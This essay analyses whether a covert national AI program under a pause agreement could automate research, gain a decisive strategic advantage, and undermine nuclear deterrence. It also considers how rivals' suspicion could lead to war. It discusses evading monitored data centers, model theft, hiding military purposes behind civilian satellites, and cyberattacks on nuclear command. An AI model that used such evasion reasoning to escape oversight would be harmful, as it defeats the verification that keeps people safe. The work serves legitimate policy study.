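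The better extra thinking can replace experiments, the less a fixed supply of experiments would slow the loop. Suppose a program gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing for experiments. If research output is the square root of the product of labor and computing, a common assumption in economics, it rises tenfold. If output is instead the harmonic mean of the two, a standard way to represent inputs that replace each other poorly, it almost doubles, and no number of additional researchers could make it fully double.

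In 2025, Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used data on leading AI companies to try to work out which assumption is closer to the truth. One version of their model suggested that labor and computing can easily replace each other. Another version, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, suggested that they can't easily do so. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair because changing one assumption reverses the answer.

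Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation of AI could take months. They think there are plausible workarounds, because better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for experiments and training runs. A program that halves the computing needed to train a given model can test twice as many such models on the same chips. This helps a lot if small experiments are informative, but much less if researchers have to test every important idea at the largest scale.

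*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on small experiments and is the source of the figure of eight H100s that Scher cites. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. He then estimated from the original papers how much computing the inventors had used. MIRI reads his data as showing that they developed about two-thirds of the innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s, the registration limit in its draft treaty. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, trained their models on one machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100.

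The hardware needed to develop the innovations in Barnett's list roughly doubled every year. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s. This still would not severely constrain a large hidden program, which could run 500 such projects at once with 500,000 H100e. Even the smelter building could run 25.

These figures probably understate how much computing power innovation takes. Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the final papers, so he missed failed attempts, the earlier research that each paper built on, and much of the later work that showed the ideas still helped in larger models. He also had to leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he did not study post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. However, he also notes that the inventors at leading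 labs had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly, so a team short of chips might manage with fewer.

Barnett's count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger gains when developers train with more computing power.

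The two studies are more compatible than they first seem. The Transformer took little computing power to invent, but its full value showed only in models far larger than the originals. A team with few chips could come up with an equally important idea and fail to recognize its importance, or recognize it and get only part of the benefit. A shortage of computing power would therefore probably slow a hidden program by more than Barnett's counts suggest, without stopping it.

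### How long a hidden program might take

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the hidden program has computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of 200 million, and roughly half of that worldwide total is used for AI research. The hidden researchers therefore have about 1/200 as much computing power as researchers working openly.

To close this gap through better algorithms alone, the hidden program would need software 200 times as efficient as what it started with. Its chips could then do what the openly used ones could do at the beginning. If efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, this takes ln 200 / ln g years.

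| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Years to a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Estimate for pretraining at small scale | 13.1 |
| 2.5× | Estimate for pretraining at frontier scale | 5.8 |
| 3× | Widely used estimate for pretraining | 4.8 |
| 6× | Hypothetical acceleration from AI researchers | 3.0 |
| 10× | Highest estimate for the whole of AI development | 2.3 |

All the rates except 6× come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and they describe an industry whose resources were growing rapidly. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold. A hidden program would have roughly the same staff and chips from year to year, and might lose some chips to failure.

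Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which corresponds to an r of about 1. Suppose a program starts at this pace but its research effort stops growing. In the simplest version of the model, its efficiency then rises by the same amount each year instead of tripling. After ten years its software would be about 12 times as efficient, compared with 59,000 times if the tripling had continued. This understates progress if AI systems do more and more of the program's research. But it shows that a hidden program could keep tripling its efficiency each year only if AI labor were already making up for the missing people and chips.

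One of the AI Futures Project's authors seems to have a slower rate in mind. In an online discussion, the author imagined a world that had dismantled its chip industry and a covert project with 100,000 chips. Between 2030 and 2040, the project improves its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100, or 1.3× to 1.6× a year. At those rates, a 200-fold gain would take between 11 and 23 years. By 2040, the project is a few years away from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow a few years later. The author did not think it obvious how such a situation would go.

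A rate of around 1.5× seems reasonable for a program that still relies mainly on human researchers. A program in which AI systems did most of the work might sustain 2.5× or 3×, but 6× would probably require nearly complete automation and experiments that continued to need little compute.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a program with 1.5% of the world's computing would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. Simple arithmetic gives a shorter time. In the scenario, 1.5% is 3 million H100e, which would leave a 33-fold gap that takes 3.2 years to close at 3× a year or 8.6 years at 1.5× a year.

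The group's longer estimate must therefore rest on more than the size of the gap. Its forecasters think that computing power drives much of AI progress, so a program with a small share of it would also improve its algorithms more slowly. In the scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI systems can take over the coding in AI research, so the hidden program would have to finish automating research with few chips. Even after it matched the research computing that others had at the start, it would still have to use that computing to develop much more capable AI. The forecasters estimate about a 10% chance that a project will secretly build AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040.

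A decade or more is a defensible estimate under those conditions, but it is sensitive to them. The covert project is small only by 2029 standards. Barnett's figures imply that developers trained 2025's frontier models on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, so the project's 500,000 H100e would be at least five times as much hardware.

The most advanced public AI may also improve while the hidden program catches up. If hidden researchers improved their efficiency by 3× a year while the effective computing power of open research doubled each year, the gap would shrink by only 1.5× a year and take 13 years to close. In Plan A, public AI systems reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. A hidden program that reached that level at the same time would have no lead, though it might still be dangerous if it continued development when everyone else paused.

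Secrecy also removes some of the feedback that helps a commercial company. Better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for more chips, and customers generate data that can improve the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in their fuller model, but a program with no customers would lack them. Chip failures would also reduce the program's computing power. At the illustrative failure rate of 10% a year, a 200-fold gap between open and covert computing would widen to about 570-fold over ten years if open computing stayed constant.

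### What could make it faster

A program could save years by starting with a model that already does AI research well. A spy or hacker might copy one. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged the US government to set guidelines for protecting models from theft and to help companies fight distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's outputs. A government with a leading AI company on its territory might not need to steal a model, since it could keep a copy of that company's best one when it signed the agreement.

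Even a modest cluster could run many copies of such a model. If each copy needed a server of eight H100s, half of the smelter building's computing power could run about 1,500 AI researchers day and night. A program with 500,000 H100e could run about 31,000 on half of them and use the other half for experiments. It would then have the workforce for an intelligence explosion, and its main constraint would be how many experiments it could run.

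Better security could prevent some of this. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's monitored data centers would have outside connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. But that wouldn't help with models copied before the agreement, or with those that developers had released for anyone to download. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion worried that developers could make an existing open model dangerous with techniques discovered later.

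Progress in open research could help the program too, if its staff could read about new algorithms or steal them. If open researchers improved their algorithms by 3× a year and the hidden program copied everything, it would get its 200-fold gain in 4.8 years with no discoveries of its own. This would make the program more dangerous in absolute terms, but it wouldn't overtake the open developers, who would have the same algorithms and far more chips. Partly because of the risk of leaks, the AI Futures Project wants open progress under an agreement to come mainly from more computing, which can't leak.

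A much more efficient way of learning would upset all these estimates. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects human-level AI to come from small experiments with new kinds of algorithms. He thinks that once someone finds the right one, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. The human brain is some evidence that large efficiency gains are possible. By one common but very uncertain estimate, it performs about as many operations per second as a single H100. People also learn to read and reason from far less text than a language model does.

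Researchers have been thinking about brain-like algorithms for decades, but none of their designs has displaced methods that rely on large amounts of computing. A hidden program would employ only a small fraction of the world's AI researchers, so someone else would probably discover such a design first. If they published it, the program's advantage would be that it could use the method at full scale while others kept to the agreement. The chance of such a discovery in any given decade is hard to estimate, and it is one of the main reasons to doubt a confident forecast of a long delay.

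An agreement that starts too late is a more predictable problem. If AI systems can already do all AI research when governments sign, a hidden program can start its own feedback loop immediately. Its speed then depends on r and on how much a shortage of experiments slows it down. If there is no such shortage and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, a 200-fold gain takes 3.2 years with r at 2, 7.6 years with r at 1 and about 200 years with r at 0.5. If the first doubling takes three months, each of these periods is a quarter as long, and the fastest case takes less than ten months.

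Plan A raises the same concern. It describes covert projects as much more dangerous if an agreement begins after AI systems have taken over the coding in AI research, and it favors starting well before then.

### How close AI companies are to automating research

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, according to IFP. In a simple forecasting model from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, AI systems can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI development. IFP thinks their belief that full automation is close has empirical support, although how automation would affect the pace of progress is less clear.

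The companies report rapidly growing use of AI in their research. Anthropic said its technical staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, and that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported smaller gains, between 1.4 and 2 times. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

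None of these measures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. People are unreliable judges of their own productivity, more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and a share of computing that started near zero can still be small after growing 100-fold. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the reported productivity gains hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

Tests of the models' abilities have given mixed results. IFP describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show that AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but has low success rates on complicated debugging. A hidden program whose AI systems had these strengths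 and weaknesses would still need good human researchers, at least to find out why a large training run had gone wrong.

There is little sign yet that automation has accelerated overall progress. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, IFP reports. Either could be right about the systems it measured. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that current evaluations test parts of the feedback loop but don't show how a better AI researcher changes the productivity of later AI development.

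Cunningham and colleagues try to quantify the whole loop. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and ask how much more productive AI research becomes when the best model gains one point. They take the return to research to be about 1 and estimate that capability, on their scale, rises by about 6.5% for each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. The loop would then sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents were launched.

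This calculation applies fairly directly to a hidden program, because it tests whether progress would keep accelerating if human labor and computing stopped growing. At 9%, the loop has about 60% of the strength needed for that. A program that froze its chips and staff today would probably progress more slowly over time, even with the best current models. But Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

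The threshold is also uncertain. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase may indicate, the return to research is lower and the threshold is above 15%. If algorithms have instead improved tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, which AI research would already have passed.

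## Could a hidden program undermine nuclear deterrence?

Even with a large lead in AI, a state running a hidden program would need a way to stop a nuclear rival from retaliating. Some writers expect superintelligence to provide one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents." *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, says the leading state would have a decisive advantage only if it could undermine its rival's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

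*A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) defines mutually assured destruction as a condition in which each side recognizes that both could inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation for a nuclear attack. A secret weapon could leave a rival relying on forces that no longer protect it.

### What a first strike would have to achieve

Nuclear powers spread their weapons among silos, submarines, trucks and aircraft, partly so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time: destroy the silos, the submarines and the mobile launchers; prevent the defender from launching when its sensors detected the attack; intercept any missiles that survived; and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

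An attacker would have to be nearly certain of destroying each weapon. Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average two would survive, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13%. In practice, a single flaw in the tracking software might leave dozens intact.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

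Submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. Because a single submarine can carry more than a hundred warheads, an attacker would have to find, track and destroy every one on patrol before it could launch. AI could help the attacker by designing better sensors and picking faint signals out of noisy data. Pimpale describes radar satellites that can, in some conditions, detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Other satellites could use lasers to search for submarines as deep as 200 meters in clear weather. These methods would give only temporary sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine between sightings.

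Better detection could make a new fleet obsolete before it is complete. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its sea-based nuclear missiles. With the tenfold faster progress that Pruet and colleagues imagine, the science of undersea sensing would, before the last submarine's first deployment, already be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's life.

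The tenfold rate is an assumption, although the paper points to some real research. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes, but they must be kept very cold. AI is showing promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Faster research also wouldn't speed up every stage of development. If building sensors and testing them at sea takes half of the development time and AI can't shorten it, doing the other half ten times as fast less than doubles the overall pace.

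A country worried that its submarines could be found could keep more of them at sea, make them quieter, send out decoys or patrol in waters that its own navy protects. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon passes on a more unusual suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, out of reach of enemy ships and submarines. This might not help much against satellites, because a lake is a much smaller area to search than an ocean.

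Mobile launchers are easy targets in peacetime because Russia and China normally keep theirs at known bases. Once the launchers disperse, an attacker has to find and track them. AI could do this in near real time by combining images from drones and satellites. The attacker would then have to send each position to a weapon and hit the launcher before it moved. A truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could be 20 kilometers away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrived. Defenders can also dig tunnels, deploy decoys and move launchers at random, and Pimpale accepts that they could do some of this fairly quickly.

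### Disrupting command and stopping retaliation

An attacker might try to block the order to use nuclear weapons instead of destroying every weapon. AI systems are already good at finding flaws in software, and a hidden program could look for flaws in the computers and communications that connect a government to its nuclear forces. Pimpale thinks attackers probably couldn't hack the warning systems outright, but might be able to confuse or delay them, or make operators doubt what they saw.

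*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised it. Its leaders might then take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

Fearon thinks a defender could protect its command system by separating it more thoroughly from other networks, encrypting its radio messages and giving its forces printed tables of random codes. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back. As an older safeguard, each of Britain's submarines carries a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Giving local commanders more authority makes retaliation harder to block but also makes an unauthorized or mistaken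 launch more likely.

Better missile defense would let an attacker intercept weapons that its first strike missed, but today's defenses are far too weak for this. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike* says that the United States has only 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could target only eleven warheads, with a 37% chance that at least one would get through. One surviving submarine could launch many more than eleven.

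AI might design cheaper and more accurate interceptors, but the state facing them could add missiles and decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missile defenses altogether. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defense. Fearon raises the possibility that a desperate state would smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. That could preserve its ability to retaliate, but it would be extraordinarily dangerous.

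### Could cheaper weapons make a first strike feasible?

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that these obstacles are mostly a matter of cost. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the rival can overwhelm the interceptors by building more missiles. But if AI reduces the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the state building interceptors gains the advantage. Pimpale estimates that a state could become able to carry out a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

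The estimate is for a scenario set between 2032 and 2038, in which AI progress has continued at roughly its recent pace. AI systems can do almost all low-expertise office work and most programming but aren't necessarily superintelligent. Only the United States and China have the AI industry, military budget and arsenal to attempt such a strike. The most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most launchers are in garrison and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order retaliation.

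How much AI could reduce the cost of a weapon depends on how much of that cost is intellectual work. Pimpale estimates this share from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales make up 21% to 22%, and the rest goes to building products and providing services. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70% to 80%.

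That isn't impossible. Production includes engineering work that AI could automate, and a component can cost far more than its materials. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. However, the two companies build relatively few rockets, so research is probably a larger share of their costs than it would be in mass production. A state building tens of thousands of interceptors would spread its research costs over all of them, so automating that research would save less on each one.

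The study's scenario also includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A state would have to make and launch about 55 a day to finish in five years, or 137 a day to finish in two. Starlink, the largest satellite network in operation, has roughly ten thousand satellites and took years to build. AI might speed up the design of the interceptors and their factories, but building and launching the interceptors would still require machines, materials and rockets. Two to five years therefore seems optimistic for the whole system, although a state might manage parts of it in that time.

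Pimpale's argument about political barriers is also open to question. More accurate weapons could use smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. A leader might find that easier to contemplate, but would still have to start a nuclear war and accept that a mistake could lead to the loss of several cities.

### What a program could prepare in secret

A hidden AI program could do much of the preparation for a first strike without building any weapons. The table separates work that could be done inside a data center from work that would have to be done elsewhere.

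| Goal | What could stay inside the program | What would have to happen outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Sensor design, analysis of radar and sonar data | Building satellites and drones, trials at sea |
| Find mobile launchers | Image recognition, prediction of their movements | Surveillance flights or satellites, placing fast weapons within range |
| Disrupt nuclear command | Finding software flaws, writing attack code | Getting into the rival's networks |
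| Stop surviving missiles | Interceptor design, simulated battles | Mass production, launches and test interceptions |

Research in a data center gives outsiders less warning than traditional military science. Pruet and colleagues observe that the need for human researchers has made scientific progress slow and expensive, but has also given states some useful transparency. They don't know whether AI will make significant discoveries without the visible activity of human researchers. The experts they cite disagree about AI's effect on science. Some worry that better predictions could keep researchers using flawed theories for longer, while Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25.

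A state might conceal a few prototypes in a hangar or test them in remote waters, but the later stages would be much harder to hide. It couldn't put 100,000 interceptors into orbit without other countries noticing. A program that depended on new hardware would therefore lose much of its secrecy during the two to five years when a rival still had time to respond.

However, a state could build the equipment openly and hide its purpose. The United States plans to launch the first of a new constellation of radar satellites in 2028. Such satellites have many military and civilian uses, and if a country already had hundreds of them, its hidden program might need only new software to make them better at finding submarines. Rivals would see the satellites but not the improvement. In a partial precedent, the US Navy laid listening devices on the seabed in the 1950s to track Soviet submarines and described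 the work as oceanographic research.

Pimpale suggests a more drastic deception, in which a state disguises orbiting nuclear weapons as data centers. The Outer Space Treaty prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, and a rival that discovered them could treat them as preparation for an attack. New software for ordinary satellites would be easier to hide and easier to explain if someone found it.

Cyberattacks require the least construction that outsiders could see. But an attacker has to get into the target's network, and each check that its access still works could reveal the intrusion. Code that worked against a laboratory copy of the rival's system might fail against the real one, especially if the defender had replaced a computer or changed a procedure.

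### The choice between concealing and revealing

A state with a secret military advantage has to decide whether to tell its rival. Political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long call this the choice to conceal or reveal. A hidden capability can help a state win a war, but it can't deter or coerce anyone who doesn't know about it. If the state reveals the capability, its rival can start working on countermeasures.

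If a state's hidden AI program made it possible to track every Chinese or American missile submarine, the state could keep quiet and wait for a war, or it could use the discovery to put pressure on its rival. To be believed, it would need evidence, such as a list of where the submarines had been during the past month. But the more convincing the evidence, the more it would help the rival fix the problem. The rival could check the list against its own records, then change patrol routes, look for the source of the leak and redesign its submarines.

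A state loses less by revealing an advantage if it has others in reserve or if the rival would need decades to respond. Software weaknesses are often quick to fix once the defender understands them, so they make poor public threats. Replacing a submarine fleet takes much longer, so a state that could track a rival's submarines might decide to reveal this ability, particularly if it expected its AI to overcome any countermeasures.

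Pimpale sees similar advantages and risks in the two strategies. If a state builds its forces openly, its rival might give in without a war, but the rival also has time to protect its weapons. If the state prepares a surprise attack, the rival has less time to respond, but the plan brings no benefit unless the state fights a nuclear war, and one spy could ruin it.

A case from the Cold War shows how a spy could do this. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold secrets to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. American officials came to believe that his information had helped Soviet commanders learn how easily the US Navy could track their submarines. Later Soviet submarines were much quieter, though Walker's information was probably not the only reason.

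Keeping a capability secret can also make a crisis more dangerous. The state that has it may take a harder line because it expects to win, while its rival sees no reason to back down. Each side could act sensibly given what it knows and still end up in a war that neither expected. If the stronger side reveals its advantage during the crisis, the rival may feel that it has to use its weapons before it loses them. The program would therefore be least useful for coercion in a crisis, when its owner would most want to use it that way.

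### Dominance without defeating nuclear forces

A hidden program could matter even if it never threatened a rival's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance," an advantage that a state can gain without defeating its rival's nuclear forces. Such a state might have cyberweapons that could shut down electricity or military logistics, drones that outperformed its rival's, or much better targeting for conventional missiles.

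Such an advantage would be easier to gain than the ability to disarm a nuclear power, because it wouldn't require a perfect attack. A cyberattack that disabled 80% of an air force's supply system could decide a battle, while a first strike that destroyed 80% of a large nuclear arsenal would be a disaster for the attacker. Much of the preparation could also be done in software, although drones and missiles would still have to be built in factories.

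Fearon expects advanced AI to make conventional forces more effective, and he thinks the first state to exploit it might be able to seize or defend disputed territory. He compares this with Azerbaijan's use of drones to help take Nagorno-Karabakh. China, for instance, might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that the technology would favor defenders once several states had it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground.

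Nuclear weapons would still limit what the winner could demand. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely risky. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly said in an 80,000 Hours interview that such contests depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves."

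This limit works only if the stronger side respects it. A state that secretly gained a large conventional advantage might push its rival toward a defeat the rival wouldn't accept. It could also damage nuclear forces by accident, because some countries use the same command systems for nuclear and conventional weapons. An attack meant to cut off an army's communications could look like the start of a nuclear first strike.

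Cyberweapons could make both sides more cautious. If commanders suspect that an enemy has penetrated their systems, they may doubt their ability to carry out any complicated operation. Fearon thinks this could slightly favor peace if both sides have similar doubts. A successful hidden program would weaken that effect, since its owner would know of weaknesses in the other side's systems and might have fixed its own.

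### Why skeptics expect deterrence to survive

The physics of the ocean will limit how well even very capable AI can track submarines. Radio waves barely travel through seawater, so an underwater drone that finds a submarine can't easily report the submarine's position without coming near the surface or making noise. The drone also has to carry its own power and stay quiet enough to avoid detection. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that tracking submarines would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI. This is true even of British and Chinese submarines, even though they have to pass through known narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

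Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that even a superintelligent computer couldn't combine sensor data well enough to plan a reliable first strike, because there would be too many possibilities. A defender could make the problem harder by adding decoys. The objection is serious, but it may not rule out every attack. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems that are too hard to solve exactly, and an attacker with strong missile defenses could tolerate a few mistakes. Geist's argument is more convincing against a plan that requires near certainty.

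The attacker also couldn't test the whole plan before attacking. It could follow submarines in peacetime, fire interceptors at practice targets and rehearse each part separately, but it couldn't find out whether thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would work together against a real enemy. Fearon doesn't see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. An estimate of 99.9% would be only as good as the assumptions in the AI's simulations, and the defender would be trying to make those assumptions wrong.

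Political leaders would have to trust such a prediction with the lives of millions of their citizens. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same 80,000 Hours interview, imagines telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether he would accept it. Secrecy would make the prediction even harder to trust, because few outside experts could examine the system and the people who could might depend on the program for their careers.

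History gives some support to the view that leaders would hold back. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, new missiles might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time, but it didn't attack. This is only one case, and the Soviet Union had other ways to retaliate, but the case suggests that a government would need far more than a favorable technical assessment to start a nuclear war.

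Horowitz adds that AI might make nuclear-armed states more careful. Militaries want weapons that work and dislike giving up control over them, so they have good reason to keep people involved in nuclear decisions. Faster analysis of sensor data could give leaders more time to recognize a false alarm. He expects the states most confident in their ability to retaliate to take the fewest risks with AI. The danger is greatest early on, when people trust a new system more than it deserves. Later they may trust it too little, and their expectations come to match what it can do only with experience.

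A hidden program would probably get less of that experience, because fewer people could use and criticize its systems. Horowitz also limits his analysis to AI that performs specific tasks, not artificial general intelligence, so his conclusions don't settle what a much more powerful system could do. He acknowledges that the risks to retaliatory forces would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

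Sarah Kreps, a political scientist and another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that uncertainty about rivals' AI is more destabilizing than powerful AI itself. She thinks that moving to general AI quickly, with enough transparency for others to follow progress, could improve stability. AI systems could simulate how a crisis might develop and help governments avoid misunderstandings. Kreps assumes that governments could observe signs of progress, such as test results and the scale of training. A covert program would hide these signs, so her optimistic argument doesn't apply to it. She also warns that systems developed in secret could worsen suspicion and arms racing.

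The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, in reply to the skeptics, that nuclear weapons would give a weaker state time to strengthen its deterrent, but that without comparable AI, it couldn't do this fast enough and would eventually lose its protection. This may be right if the AI gap continues to grow for long enough. But if the arsenal protected the weaker state for ten years, that state could also use the time to acquire better AI, negotiate or persuade other states to help. The longer the process takes, the less likely the stronger state is to keep its advantage secret.

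### What would have to be true

For a hidden program to make a disarming first strike possible, all of the following conditions would have to hold:

- **The lead is large and lasts.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that being one step ahead might give little military advantage, while being fifteen steps ahead might give a great deal. Rivals could catch up by stealing models, although they would first have to know that there was something to steal.
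- **AI speeds up physical engineering as well as software.** A program that designed brilliant sensors but had to wait ten years for factories and sea trials would give its rival a long time to adapt.
- **Every important part of the rival's arsenal becomes vulnerable at the same time.** Finding the submarines wouldn't be enough if dozens of mobile launchers survived and missile defenses couldn't stop their warheads.
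- **The visible preparations don't alarm anyone.** The state would have to explain its satellites, interceptors and missile movements for years, or rely on equipment that it already had.
- **The rival doesn't change its forces in time.** Even without learning about the program, it might introduce quieter submarines or put more launchers on the road for unrelated reasons.
- **Leaders believe the plan will work and are willing to use it.** If they wanted to coerce the rival instead, they would have to reveal enough to be convincing without allowing it to escape the threat.

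Several of the technical conditions might be met together, because a sufficiently powerful AI could help design the sensors, plan the factories and predict the rival's countermeasures. The political conditions would remain uncertain however good the AI was, because it could not test its predictions about nuclear war against a real one.

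## What would rivals do if they suspected a hidden program?

A government that suspects a hidden AI program has to decide how to respond before it knows whether the program exists. Waiting for proof could let the program succeed first, while acting on suspicion could mean attacking a country that was keeping its promises. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than how fast the technology is advancing. He considers an attack meant to slow a rival's "real or imagined progress" the most relevant path to war.

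Suspicion can also create the evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose China has no hidden program, but American officials think it might. They restart research that an agreement had stopped and prepare cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. Chinese officials notice and, knowing the accusation is false, may see it as an excuse for these moves. They respond by spreading out their chips and moving researchers to guarded sites. These precautions would look a lot like a hidden program to an American analyst, even though Mueller lists concealment among the ordinary ways to protect AI facilities from attack.

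### Why a feared program can lead to war

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle they should prefer a deal that gives each at least what it would get by fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. A hidden program creates two of the obstacles the paper identifies. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by lying about them. The second is that a state may be unable to make a believable promise about what it will do once it is stronger.

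Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100 points. If they fight now, the war destroys 15 points, and the state that fears decline can expect to get 50 and its rival 35. Both would do better with a deal that gave them 55 and 45. But suppose the rival will soon have AI that lets it win almost any war, so that fighting later would get the declining state only 20 points. The rival can promise to respect the deal, but once it has the AI, it could demand a new one that leaves the declining state with little more than 20. The declining state foresees this, so it fights now for the 50 points it can expect.

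Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this kind of war comes from large, rapid shifts in power. If the declining state in the example lost one point a year for thirty years, preventing any single year's loss would not be worth a war that destroyed 15 points. An intelligence explosion could cause the whole 30-point loss in a year or less.

Fearon and Powell mostly treat the shift in power as outside the two states' control, but a government chooses to build an AI program, and its rival may not see it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modeled this situation in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If the rival can see the investment, its threat of war is credible, and there is neither a program nor a war. If the rival can't see it, the builder may gamble on finishing before anyone notices. The rival knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence.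 A rule of never attacking without proof would avoid mistaken wars, but governments considering a secret program would then know they were safe from attack if they hid it well.

Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to wage it mistakenly against a country that isn't building anything. An effective threat deters most of the states that would otherwise have started a program, so a larger share of the remaining suspicions is false.

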